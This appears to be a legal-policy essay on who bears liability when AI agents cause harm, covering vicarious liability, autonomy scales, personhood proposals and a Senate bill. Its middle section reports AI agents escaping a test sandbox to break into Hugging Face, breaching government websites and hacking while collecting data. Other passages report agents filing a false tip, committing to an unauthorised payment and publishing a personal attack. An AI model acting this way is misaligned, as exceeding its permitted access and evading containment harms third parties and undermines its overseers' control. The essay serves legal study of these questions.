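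Legislators could instead make some duties impossible to delegate. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a California driver's brakes failed after a garage had overhauled them badly. She had no reason to suspect a fault, but Roger Traynor, by then chief justice, held that she could not delegate her duty to maintain the brakes. If a pharmacy had the same kind of duty to give safe advice about doses, it would be liable for the AI agent's unsafe advice however little it supervised the agent. Checking the agent's answers would reduce the damages the pharmacy paid and would not expose it to more liability.

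Such a duty usually makes another party pay only if somebody was careless. The garage was careless, but software can't be careless in the ordinary sense. A court could compare the AI agent's answer with what a careful pharmacist would have said. This comparison works where human professionals do the same job, but less well for tasks that no human has ever done.

Another way to remove the incentive is to base liability on who benefits instead of who has control. According to a 2022 article quoted by AI Digital Ethics Utrecht, modern vicarious liability "does not require control as a necessary condition". English courts, for example, also consider whether the work was part of the defendant's business and whether the defendant created the risk by assigning it. The pharmacy benefits from the AI agent's advice with or without a pharmacist, but so do the company that sells the agent, the developer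 of the underlying model and, when the advice is good, the customer. A test based on benefit alone would need some way to choose among them.

Part B of the ABC test might help. Advising on doses is a pharmacy's usual business, so the pharmacy would be liable for an AI agent that does it, whereas an agent that controls the heating would be more like an outside plumber. The reasoning is similar in *Mobley v. Workday*, where the function employers had delegated mattered more than how the vendor performed it. The pharmacy might describe itself as a technology company, but Uber's experience before Judge Schulman suggests that judges can reject such descriptions.

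*Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) concludes that most available models of vicarious liability fail its criteria, which include good outcomes and a realistic chance of adoption. Even a model that identified the right employer would leave open which acts count as part of the job. An employer is generally still liable if a van driver makes a small detour for coffee, but not if the driver takes the van to the beach for the weekend, which lawyers call a frolic. Yao (2026) applies this distinction to "autonomous drift" in AI agents, alongside strict product liability. An AI agent has no time off or personal errands, so a court could reasonably treat everything it does while running a company's task as part of the job. If courts accepted the frolic defence instead, it would most help companies whose AI agents behave least predictably.

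## Harm nobody ordered: the AI intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. As far as anyone has established, no human told them to. Perplexity's shopping assistant and Air Canada's chatbot, by contrast, were doing roughly the job people had given them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

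On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had been taking an internal test of hacking ability. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that the company says it never intended to release. OpenAI had left off the safeguards that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability. It intended the agents to stay in an isolated environment, but they took solutions to the test from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on the test.

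Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident didn't affect customer data, which is consistent with this finding only if OpenAI meant its own customers' data.

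It is less clear who noticed first. OpenAI's July statement says its security team discovered unusual activity. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Both could be true if staff saw something odd without realising that the agents were attacking another company. The number of agents is also uncertain: the state puts it at about 700, while *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives about 1,200.

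### Later disclosures

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June. The agents got into a Medicare data portal but not individuals' medical records, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). The Australian government learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened.

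Some of the agents may have hacked websites outside any hacking test. Researchers cited in The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI AI agents attempted unauthorized website hacks* said that OpenAI's agents were told to collect ordinary data and hacked into websites when they struggled to get it. If so, better containment of hacking tests won't be enough to prevent such intrusions. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, adds that the agents may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange as late as September, though the evidence is only suggestive.

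Anthropic has had incidents too. ABC News reported in October that, according to officials, an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Reuters reported that Claude had accessed paywalled vote count data from the state of Georgia. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites both reports. Four nonprofits brought the complaint in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. A false tip isn't an intrusion, and neither incident is as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

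### What the lawsuits add

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29. LASST wants a court to order the company to stop its agents from hacking again (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought his own suit on November 16.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping in the weeks before July, and that the company admitted to investigators losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state's list includes the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation. The figure of 80 should be fairly easy to check because it comes from OpenAI's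 own answers. It is harder to establish whether staff ignored warnings, since that depends on what they saw and understood at the time.

OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit" and complains that the state's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab faces.

### Why nobody fits the crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. The agents behaved as if they intended to, but software isn't a person, so a court can't convict it. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI's engineers wanted to attack Hugging Face. A company can commit a crime through its employees because American courts attribute an employee's intent to the employer, but some employee must have had that intent.

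Calling the agents tools doesn't identify a person who wanted the intrusions. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit could say that the shopper accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, because the shopper wanted that access. OpenAI was the user of its own agents, but it wanted them to hack only its test targets.

The engineers did tell the agents to hack something, but attacking your own test computers isn't a crime, so they had no criminal intent. A prosecutor might compare them to someone who shoots at one person and kills another, who is guilty of murder because the law transfers the intent to the actual victim. The comparison fails because shooting at the first person was already a crime, so the shooter had a criminal intent to transfer.

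The better argument is that OpenAI knew what would happen. Criminal law often treats people who are practically certain of a result much like people who want it. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. California's own hacking law, which also allows civil claims, applies to anyone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes such access, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. Internal messages showing that staff watched agents attack outsiders and kept the test running could meet that requirement, though proof that they merely knew an escape was possible probably couldn't.

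Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators in September that existing law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for hacking by AI agents when no human intended it, 葉 reports.

### What each civil claim requires

Much of civil law doesn't require intent. The table shows what a plaintiff would have to prove under five kinds of claim.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove |
|---|---|
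| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, tested or contained its agents carelessly, and so caused a loss that the law compensates |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity is uncommon, carries a serious risk that reasonable care can't remove, and caused the kind of harm that makes it dangerous |
| Product liability | A product on the market had a defect that injured the plaintiff or damaged property |
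| Unfair competition | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public |
| Public nuisance | The company created or helped create a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares |

OpenAI can defend its decision to leave the safeguards off, since nobody can measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try, but it still had to contain the test. A negligence case would therefore depend mostly on how OpenAI contained and monitored the agents. OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments and more monitoring, but California courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove earlier negligence.

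Pointing to other labs' practices would help OpenAI only a little. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for losing barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although few tugs carried them. American courts have since accepted that a whole industry can be careless. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

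The type of loss may be the harder problem for victims. Much of the cost of an intrusion is staff time and investigation, and California usually doesn't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss. In 2019 its Supreme Court rejected negligence claims from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak emptied a neighbourhood. It isn't clear whether copying someone's data counts as property damage.

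Negligence law also leaves victims uncompensated when a company has been careful. Suppose good containment cuts the chance of a break-in during a year of testing from 10% to 1%. A lab that pays for it isn't negligent, so if the agents escape anyway, the victim bears the loss. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders.

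Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would fill this gap. Courts have applied it to blasting and to storing explosives, and very few companies test powerful hacking agents with their safeguards off. But a plaintiff who claims both negligence and strict liability has to give two different accounts of the risk. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in a "flawed and exploitable" test environment, which suggests that a better environment would have contained the agent. The nonprofits suing five companies allege that no reliable method of control exists, which suits strict liability better, although they are suing under unfair-competition law. Courts have also mostly reserved the doctrine for physical harm, so it would be much easier to apply to an agent that shut down a hospital's ventilators than to one that stole test answers.

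Product liability can cover bystanders such as Hugging Face. California extended it to bystanders in 1969, partly because they have no chance to inspect a product before it hurts them. But the doctrine applies to products on the market. OpenAI never sold the research model, and it ran GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards that customers get. If a customer's AI agent attacked a stranger's computers, the stranger would have a better claim.

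Bonta's unfair-competition claim largely avoids the question of autonomy, because it targets what people at OpenAI said and did. He alleges the company assured the public of robust monitoring and secure test environments while breaking its own policies. To show that these statements were deceptive, he has to prove they were likely to mislead the public, but not that anyone at OpenAI meant them to. Private plaintiffs under the same law must also have lost money or property, which could be an obstacle for the nonprofits.

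This claim does little for Hugging Face, because the law provides for court orders, restitution and penalties, but not damages. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation per person misled, which could make the total enormous.

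Against the nuisance claim, OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's servers are private property, so a break-in there doesn't interfere with a public right. Bonta answers that unsafe tests endanger everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. That argument makes the claim better suited to stopping future tests than to compensating past victims.

### California's AB 316

AB 316, a California law that took effect on January 1, 2026, before the attack, bars a defence based on AI autonomy in civil cases. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue that the system autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm. LASST relies on this law and argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

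Under AB 316, plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law creates no strict liability and that defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and shares of fault. Under the hacking law, LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". AB 316 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't help a nonprofit whose computers nobody attacked.

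AB 316 also does not decide who owes a duty of care to whom. A business with a purely financial loss faces the same obstacle as before. A developer could still dispute causation by arguing that a customer removed its safeguards and that the attack would not have happened with them in place.

The jury also decides how to divide the fault. Suppose an AI agent ruins equipment worth $100,000 at a clinic, and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the model's developer, 30% to the company that deployed the agent, and 20% to the clinic for ignoring security warnings. The clinic recovers $80,000. AB 316 should stop the two companies from assigning a share of the fault to the agent itself, which could have reduced the clinic's recovery, but it provides no guidance on choosing the percentages.

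OpenAI can't escape liability by arguing that its agents acted autonomously, but its engineers can draw on much of the same evidence to testify that no careful lab would have expected the agents to attack an outside company. That testimony would be more convincing about the first such attack than about the next one, because the whole industry now knows what happened to Hugging Face.

### Gervais and Nay on intent without a person

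Gervais and Nay go further than barring a defence. They would attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or companies behind it, and they call the AI "the means of attribution, not its target." They think autonomy alone should leave no gap in responsibility. Courts find that companies intended things even though companies have no minds, and courts could likewise treat an AI system's conduct as intentional.

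Lee and colleagues propose five factors for deciding when to do this, though they note that these are not a recognised legal test. Three point towards intent in the July attack: the agents went far beyond their instructions, they pursued their goal past many obstacles, and they were taking a high-risk test. A fourth, whether the system was designed to win people's trust, hardly applies because Hugging Face never chose to deal with the agents. The fifth is how well anyone can explain or reconstruct what the system did, which depends on OpenAI's records.

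Because of the factor about initiative, a company's usual defence, that its AI agent strayed far from its instructions, gives the court more reason to treat the agent's conduct as intentional.

This approach makes sense for compensation, since OpenAI chose to run the test and Hugging Face had no say in it. It is harder to accept in criminal law. When a court attributes intent to a company, some human employee usually had that intent. If courts attributed an agent's intent to the engineer who tried to contain it, they would punish her for something she had tried to prevent. They could avoid this by also considering how closely the agent followed a human plan, as some have proposed.

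### The Senate proposals

A Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents on September 30 (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). By the next day, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

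Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to 葉, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

OpenAI was both operator and developer in July. The operator test gives a company some reason not to monitor its agents, because the less it monitors them, the less it knows about what they are likely to do. The developer test mostly avoids this problem by including the words "should have known". Any leading model can now hack, so developers could rarely deny knowing that theirs can, and most cases would depend on which precautions were reasonable.

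One objection is that this comes close to imprisoning people for negligence. Criminal law usually punishes harm that people intended or risks they consciously took, but "should have known" also covers an engineer who made an honest misjudgement. American law makes exceptions. Prosecutors can convict the head of a food company over a rat-infested warehouse without proving intent, though usually of a minor offence. Congress could reduce the problem by keeping the developer test for civil claims and requiring proof of recklessness for a prison sentence.

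The bill could also discourage useful work. OpenAI argues that security teams need models that can find weaknesses before attackers do. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download have a different worry, because users can remove the safeguards. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban downloadable models, arguing that they strengthen defences. The bill could have the same effect as a ban if courts decided that no precaution on such a model was good enough.

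According to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026), Hawley, a sponsor of the AI LEAD Act, also wants product-liability standards for AI developers. His push for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by January 2027. Even if the new bill passes, prosecutors couldn't apply it to the attack on Hugging Face, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

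## Proposals to match legal duties to degrees of autonomy

The bills before the Senate would treat all AI agents the same way, however autonomous they are. Several researchers want the law to distinguish degrees of autonomy, either by grading AI agents on a scale or by creating a legal status between a thing and a person.

### Two scales for AI agents

Long before self-driving cars, Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank interface, proposes a newer scale that borrows from the UK's law on automated vehicles. It sorts AI agents into five levels according to how broad their tasks are, whether the user or the software decides when and how to act, and which tools and websites the software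 can reach. As the level rises, liability moves from the user towards the developers. Interface would often hold everyone who built the model or the software around it jointly responsible, so that a victim needn't work out which of them was at fault.

The proposal is inconsistent about where responsibility starts to shift away from users. The summary puts this at levels 3 and 4, but in the main text users remain liable up to level 3. Either way, the scale has five levels but only one major threshold, much like the SAE levels for cars.

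Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role alone. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs everything, and at level 2 the user is a collaborator who shares the work. At level 3 the AI agent leads but consults the user about preferences. At level 4 it asks for approval only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user can watch, and can stop the agent only with an emergency switch.

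They would base "autonomy certificates" on these levels. A developer would give an outside body a working AI agent and evidence that it won't act above a stated level. The body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own tests and issue a certificate for that combination of model, tools and environment. If the developer changed any of these, it would have to renew the certificate.

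Feng and colleagues want to separate autonomy from capability, but the suggested test partly measures capability. Testers first run the AI agent alone, then add more human help in each round until it reaches a target success rate. An agent that reaches the target alone counts as level 5. A sloppy agent that never asks for help and often fails would therefore miss level 5, although it is the kind that most needs watching.

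### Sorting the harmful step

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts use the log of what the user and the AI system did to classify the step that caused the harm as pure tool use, collaborative planning, or autonomous drift. In pure tool use, the user controls every step. In collaborative planning, either the user sets a goal and the AI system chooses the means, or the AI system gives advice and the user acts on it. In autonomous drift, the AI system pursues something the user never asked for.

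A court would check the log to see whether a human set a goal, whether recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful one, whether the harmful step was within the software's permissions, and whether the software crossed a high-risk boundary, such as an irreversible payment, without confirmation.

Yao discusses a real case in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao treats the sponsorship as an unauthorised means to an authorised goal, so Heyneman resembles a client, who generally isn't liable for a contractor's methods. The company that let the software agree to payments without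 a spending cap or a confirmation could be liable instead. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to spend, he might share the blame.

This reasoning concerns who compensates whom for harm, but Heyneman's immediate problem was whether he owed the organisers money, a question of contract and agency law. Yao proposes handling drift under strict product liability, which generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. The framework fits another of its examples better, in which a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The operator had let the agent blog about its work, so the delegation was collaborative, but writing the attack was closer to drift.

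### The purchasing assistant under two schemes

Suppose a user wants one shirt and ends up with a monthly shirt subscription. The table shows how the two schemes would probably classify each setting of the purchasing assistant.

| Setting | Level under Feng and colleagues | The subscription under Yao's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | 1 | Tool use, or advice the user followed |
| Fill the basket | 2 | Tool use, or advice the user followed |
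| Buy on approval | 4 | Collaborative planning, with confirmation |
| Buy within a limit | 4 if it asks above the limit, 5 if it never asks | Collaborative planning, without confirmation |
| Buy unasked | 5 | Collaborative planning or drift, depending on the log |

The schemes disagree most about what changes when a user stops approving every action and sets a limit instead. At level 4, users can choose in advance which actions need their approval, so a user who changes "ask me every time" to "ask me above $30" stays at the same level. Under Yao's framework, the missing confirmation could shift liability to the provider. A competing scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates software that acts only after approval from software that acts alone within set bounds.

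The subscription in the last row is a means to the user's goal if she told the assistant to keep her wardrobe stocked, but drift if she never mentioned clothes. A provider could exploit this distinction by having every new user tick a box labelled "help me with my shopping", which would put a broad human goal at the start of every log.

### Who sets the level

An autonomy certificate states a system's maximum level of autonomy, so an assistant sold with all five settings would need a level 5 certificate, even for customers who approve every purchase. If legal duties followed the certificate, the provider would take on duties for autonomy that many customers never use, and it might remove the top settings. If duties followed the current setting, the provider could ship the assistant in its strictest mode and let users switch out of it with one tap. Many users probably would switch, as experienced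 users of Claude Code often do.

Certificates would also need frequent renewal, because developers often change their models and tools. Feng and colleagues propose a faster process for minor changes. A certifier that developers choose and pay would have a reason to be lenient.

Interface proposes that courts and insurers use its levels as a guide. It acknowledges that the UK authorises self-driving cars before anyone uses them, while nobody does the same for AI agents, so users have to choose one more carefully. It also warns that if less control always meant less liability, people might carelessly pick the most autonomous agents, believing they were "off the hook".

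Yao's more flexible answer is to treat a change of setting as one more event in the log. A user who makes an informed and specific choice of autonomous mode takes on more of the fault. But permission to "send replies autonomously" wouldn't excuse a design that lets software invent defamatory claims about a third party. Because the provider usually keeps the log, Yao would let courts hold missing or selective records against the company that controlled them.

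### Whether more levels shrink the jumps

In the numerical model of a firm choosing how much autonomy to sell, a duty costing 10 applied above an autonomy of 0.8. Suppose legislators replace this single threshold with four, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, each adding a duty costing 2.5.

| Size of firm | Choice with one threshold | Choice with four thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth of the original | 0.8 | 0.4 |
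| The original firm | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| One and a half times the original | 0.8 | 1 |

The original firm still stops at 0.8, where it earns 40.5 after paying for three duties, compared with 40 at full autonomy. The larger firm now goes to full autonomy, because crossing the last threshold costs it 2.5 and brings in 3. The small firm used to sell at 0.8 and owe nothing, but now it does best at 0.4.

Splitting a duty therefore makes each jump smaller and reduces the distortion at the top of the scale, but it adds thresholds that apply to smaller firms and creates more boundaries to dispute. This approach only works if legislators actually split the duty. Interface suggests that strict liability might suit level 5 and perhaps some of level 4, which would leave a large jump near the top.

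Interface sees some benefit in that jump because developers might stay at level 3 or 4 and add controls such as sign-off for purchases. However, Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4.

### Whether autonomy tracks risk

One hypothetical purchasing assistant buys without asking, but only goods that the user can return. It makes 100 purchases a year and gets 2% of them wrong, at €5 in return postage each, so its expected cost is €10 a year. Another never buys without approval, but it recommends used cars without checking their history. It proposes four cars a year to a family business, 10% of them are bad buys that would lose €2,000 each, and the owner catches half of those. Its expected cost is 4 × 0.1 × 0.5 × €2,000 = €400 a year.

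A scale that measures only autonomy would impose more duties on the cautious assistant. Feng and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, noting that a level 4 AI agent that needs one simple approval may be about as risky as a level 5 agent. Interface's scale does better because it also includes what the software can reach, so an assistant restricted to returnable goods might get a lower level. But the level then no longer measures autonomy alone, and two AI agents could share a level for quite different reasons.

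Interface defends its focus on autonomy by arguing that regulators find potential harm hard to quantify, and that rules for particular uses work poorly for software that can do almost anything. Both points are fair, but autonomy is hard to quantify too, as interface acknowledges.

### A status between thing and person

*Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) proposes sorting AI systems into three tiers by how deeply they are involved in computing, the physical world, social life and independent thinking. Systems in the lowest tier, such as factory robots and recommendation algorithms, would be subject to stricter product liability. Makers of systems in the middle tier, such as companion robots and AI tutors, would owe duties of care to people who become attached to these systems. The highest tier is for future systems deeply involved in all four areas, which could receive a limited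 form of legal personhood.

Social involvement counts most in this scheme, so it can reverse the ranking of the purchasing assistants. A chatty assistant that only suggests shirts could reach the middle tier if a lonely user grew attached to it, while one that silently spent her money might stay in the lowest. A system can also change tier without a design change, as when a cleaning robot becomes an elderly person's main companion. Ning and Ding would reassess systems after major updates or, for example, after 12 months of use. Reassessment could place identical robots from neighbouring homes in different tiers, and the manufacturer would have to learn a lot about its customers' private lives to know its duties.

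Their middle tier also protects the system from "arbitrary deactivation". Sudden withdrawal can distress users, but a duty to give them notice would deal with that. A right held by the software could delay an operator who needs to switch it off quickly.

In 2018, the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner proposed a narrower status called partial legal capacity. Software could make contracts for a principal, and its misconduct could make the principal liable, but it wouldn't become a full legal person. Such a status is possible because legal personhood can be partial. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) draws on the legal philosopher Visa Kurki, who sees personhood as a bundle of rights, duties and powers that the law can combine in different ways. A company, for example, can own a house but can't marry. In the shirt subscription case, partial capacity would let a court ask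 what authority the assistant had, but it wouldn't give the assistant any money to compensate the shop.

O'Keefe et al. (2025) make another proposal, "law-following AI", which would give software duties but no rights. Developers would build AI agents to obey a broad range of existing laws, and those laws would apply to the agents directly. At present, a law against hacking applies only to people and companies, so strictly speaking an AI agent can't break it.

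If AI agents have no legal duties, courts could still ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe (2025) argues in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that this comparison will work less well as AI agents do things no human can, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once. Giving AI agents duties would also make vicarious liability easier to apply, because an employer is vicariously liable only if its employee acted wrongfully, and software without duties cannot act wrongfully.

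That is an advantage, though a legislature could achieve much the same by making companies liable for conduct that would be wrongful in a human. Building the duties into software is harder. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that developers can't make unlawful conduct impossible just by writing rules into a system, because a trained model doesn't behave like ordinary code. The proposal also brings back a binary category, since somebody has to decide which software counts as an AI agent with duties. *Defining AI Agents* treats autonomy as only one of five traits that might qualify software as an agent.

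### Personhood as a shield

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected to AI personhood in 2017 because people could use it to avoid responsibility. Ning and Ding, who summarise the objection, call this "responsibility laundering". Suppose a provider registered every purchasing assistant as a legal person with €50 in assets. A user who lost €900 could sue the assistant and win, but would recover only €50.

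Something similar has happened with legal persons that aren't software. When the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments, collapsed in 1985 with large debts, the English courts held that creditors couldn't recover the money from its member states.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a limited legal personhood for AI systems, meant to ensure that somebody can compensate victims when they can't trace the harm to a particular human's fault. The AI system would need assets or insurance to pay them. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) accepts that legislators could create corporate structures for AI systems if any limit on liability is transparent and the usual company rules apply. But if the victim's protection comes from insurance, legislators can require the provider to buy it without making the AI system a legal person.

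Several US states have ruled out AI personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the definition of "person", according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. Its sponsors cited robots appointed as chief executives and chatbots on election ballots, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, but it had not become law by June, when its sponsor was considering how to revive some of his AI proposals, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

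Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, criticises these bans on AI personhood in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). He thinks they permanently settle an open scientific question, and suggests that they should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. "Permanently" is too strong, because a legislature can repeal its own statutes, though many rarely do. He also notes that sponsors mainly want to stop companies from blaming their software. A ban on personhood does little to prevent this, since companies can already try to shift blame in other ways. A law like California's AB 316 addresses the problem directly.

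The bans seem compatible with law-following AI, which doesn't make software a person. But under Tennessee's definition, a law addressed to any "person" would not apply to AI agents, so legislators would have to impose duties on them expressly.

### The company without members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in the 2010s that software could in effect acquire legal capacity under existing American company law. In his scenario, a founder sets up a limited liability company whose operating agreement requires it to follow a particular program's output. The founder transfers money to the company and then withdraws, leaving it with no members. The company can still own property, make contracts and sue, and the program controls how it does so.

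The last step, leaving the LLC without members, is the weak point, because a widely used model law requires an LLC to dissolve after 90 consecutive days without any. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule, or that two such companies could own each other. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, disputed Bayern's reading of the statutes. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the possibility seriously and warned that criminals could use companies run by algorithms.

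A judge would probably look for a reason to reject a company set up only to have no human owner. But *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a company whose human founder gives AI agents initial instructions and then leaves them to run the business without oversight. A court may struggle to hold him vicariously liable for what the agents do, even though he still owns the company.

The personhood bans mostly don't cover this route because the legal person is the company, not the software. Idaho's statute, in *Idaho Legislation*, even preserves the status of business entities that state law recognised before July 2022. Ohio is considering a bill that would come closer to blocking the route by barring AI systems from serving as managers, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*. A founder could respond by appointing a human manager who signs whatever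 the program proposes.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every registered AI agent have an identified legal person behind it, and that organisations deal only with registered agents. A company is also a legal person, so this would stop Bayern's scheme only if the register required that person to be a human or an adequately insured company.

### Keeping the categories and grading the duty

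Legislators could keep the existing legal categories and vary the duties within them according to a system's autonomy. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) thinks AI agents call for targeted changes to the law on compensation for harm rather than an overhaul. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that the law keep treating AI as property and use how a system operates as evidence of whether the humans behind it were at fault.

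Negligence law can already do much of the work of matching duties to autonomy. Suppose one in 100,000 purchases made through an AI assistant is of an unsafe product that causes €10,000 of harm, an average of 10 cents per purchase. A safety check costs 5 cents per purchase and catches every unsafe product. If users approve each order and catch 60% of the unsafe products themselves, the check prevents only 4 cents of harm, and a careful provider could omit it. If the assistant buys without asking, the check prevents the full 10 cents of harm, and omitting it is careless. The provider's duty therefore grows with the assistant's autonomy, although no statute defines levels of autonomy. The duty also depends on the risk, since the check would never be worthwhile for goods that can't hurt anyone.

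The result still changes abruptly at a threshold. A provider that leaves out the check is careless if users catch 49% of unsafe orders but not if they catch 51%. Dividing the damages by share of fault makes the change more gradual. If a user suffers €10,000 of harm from a product that the assistant bought unasked, a jury might assign 90% of the fault to a careless provider, which would then pay €9,000. If she had tapped through a clear warning, the jury might assign the provider 40%, and it would pay €4,000.

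A drawback of any legal standard is its uncertainty. Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would reduce this by requiring features that anyone can check for, including tamper-evident logs and a confirmation before any high-risk action. Yao acknowledges, however, that users may start confirming out of habit.

Contracts are harder to grade by autonomy, because a shop needs to know whether it has made a sale. Legislators could instead grade the remedy by giving buyers longer to cancel when no human approved the purchase. That would still be a threshold, and shops and users would still argue about whether a tap on a screen counted as approval, but much less would be at stake because the answer would only change the cancellation period by a few days.
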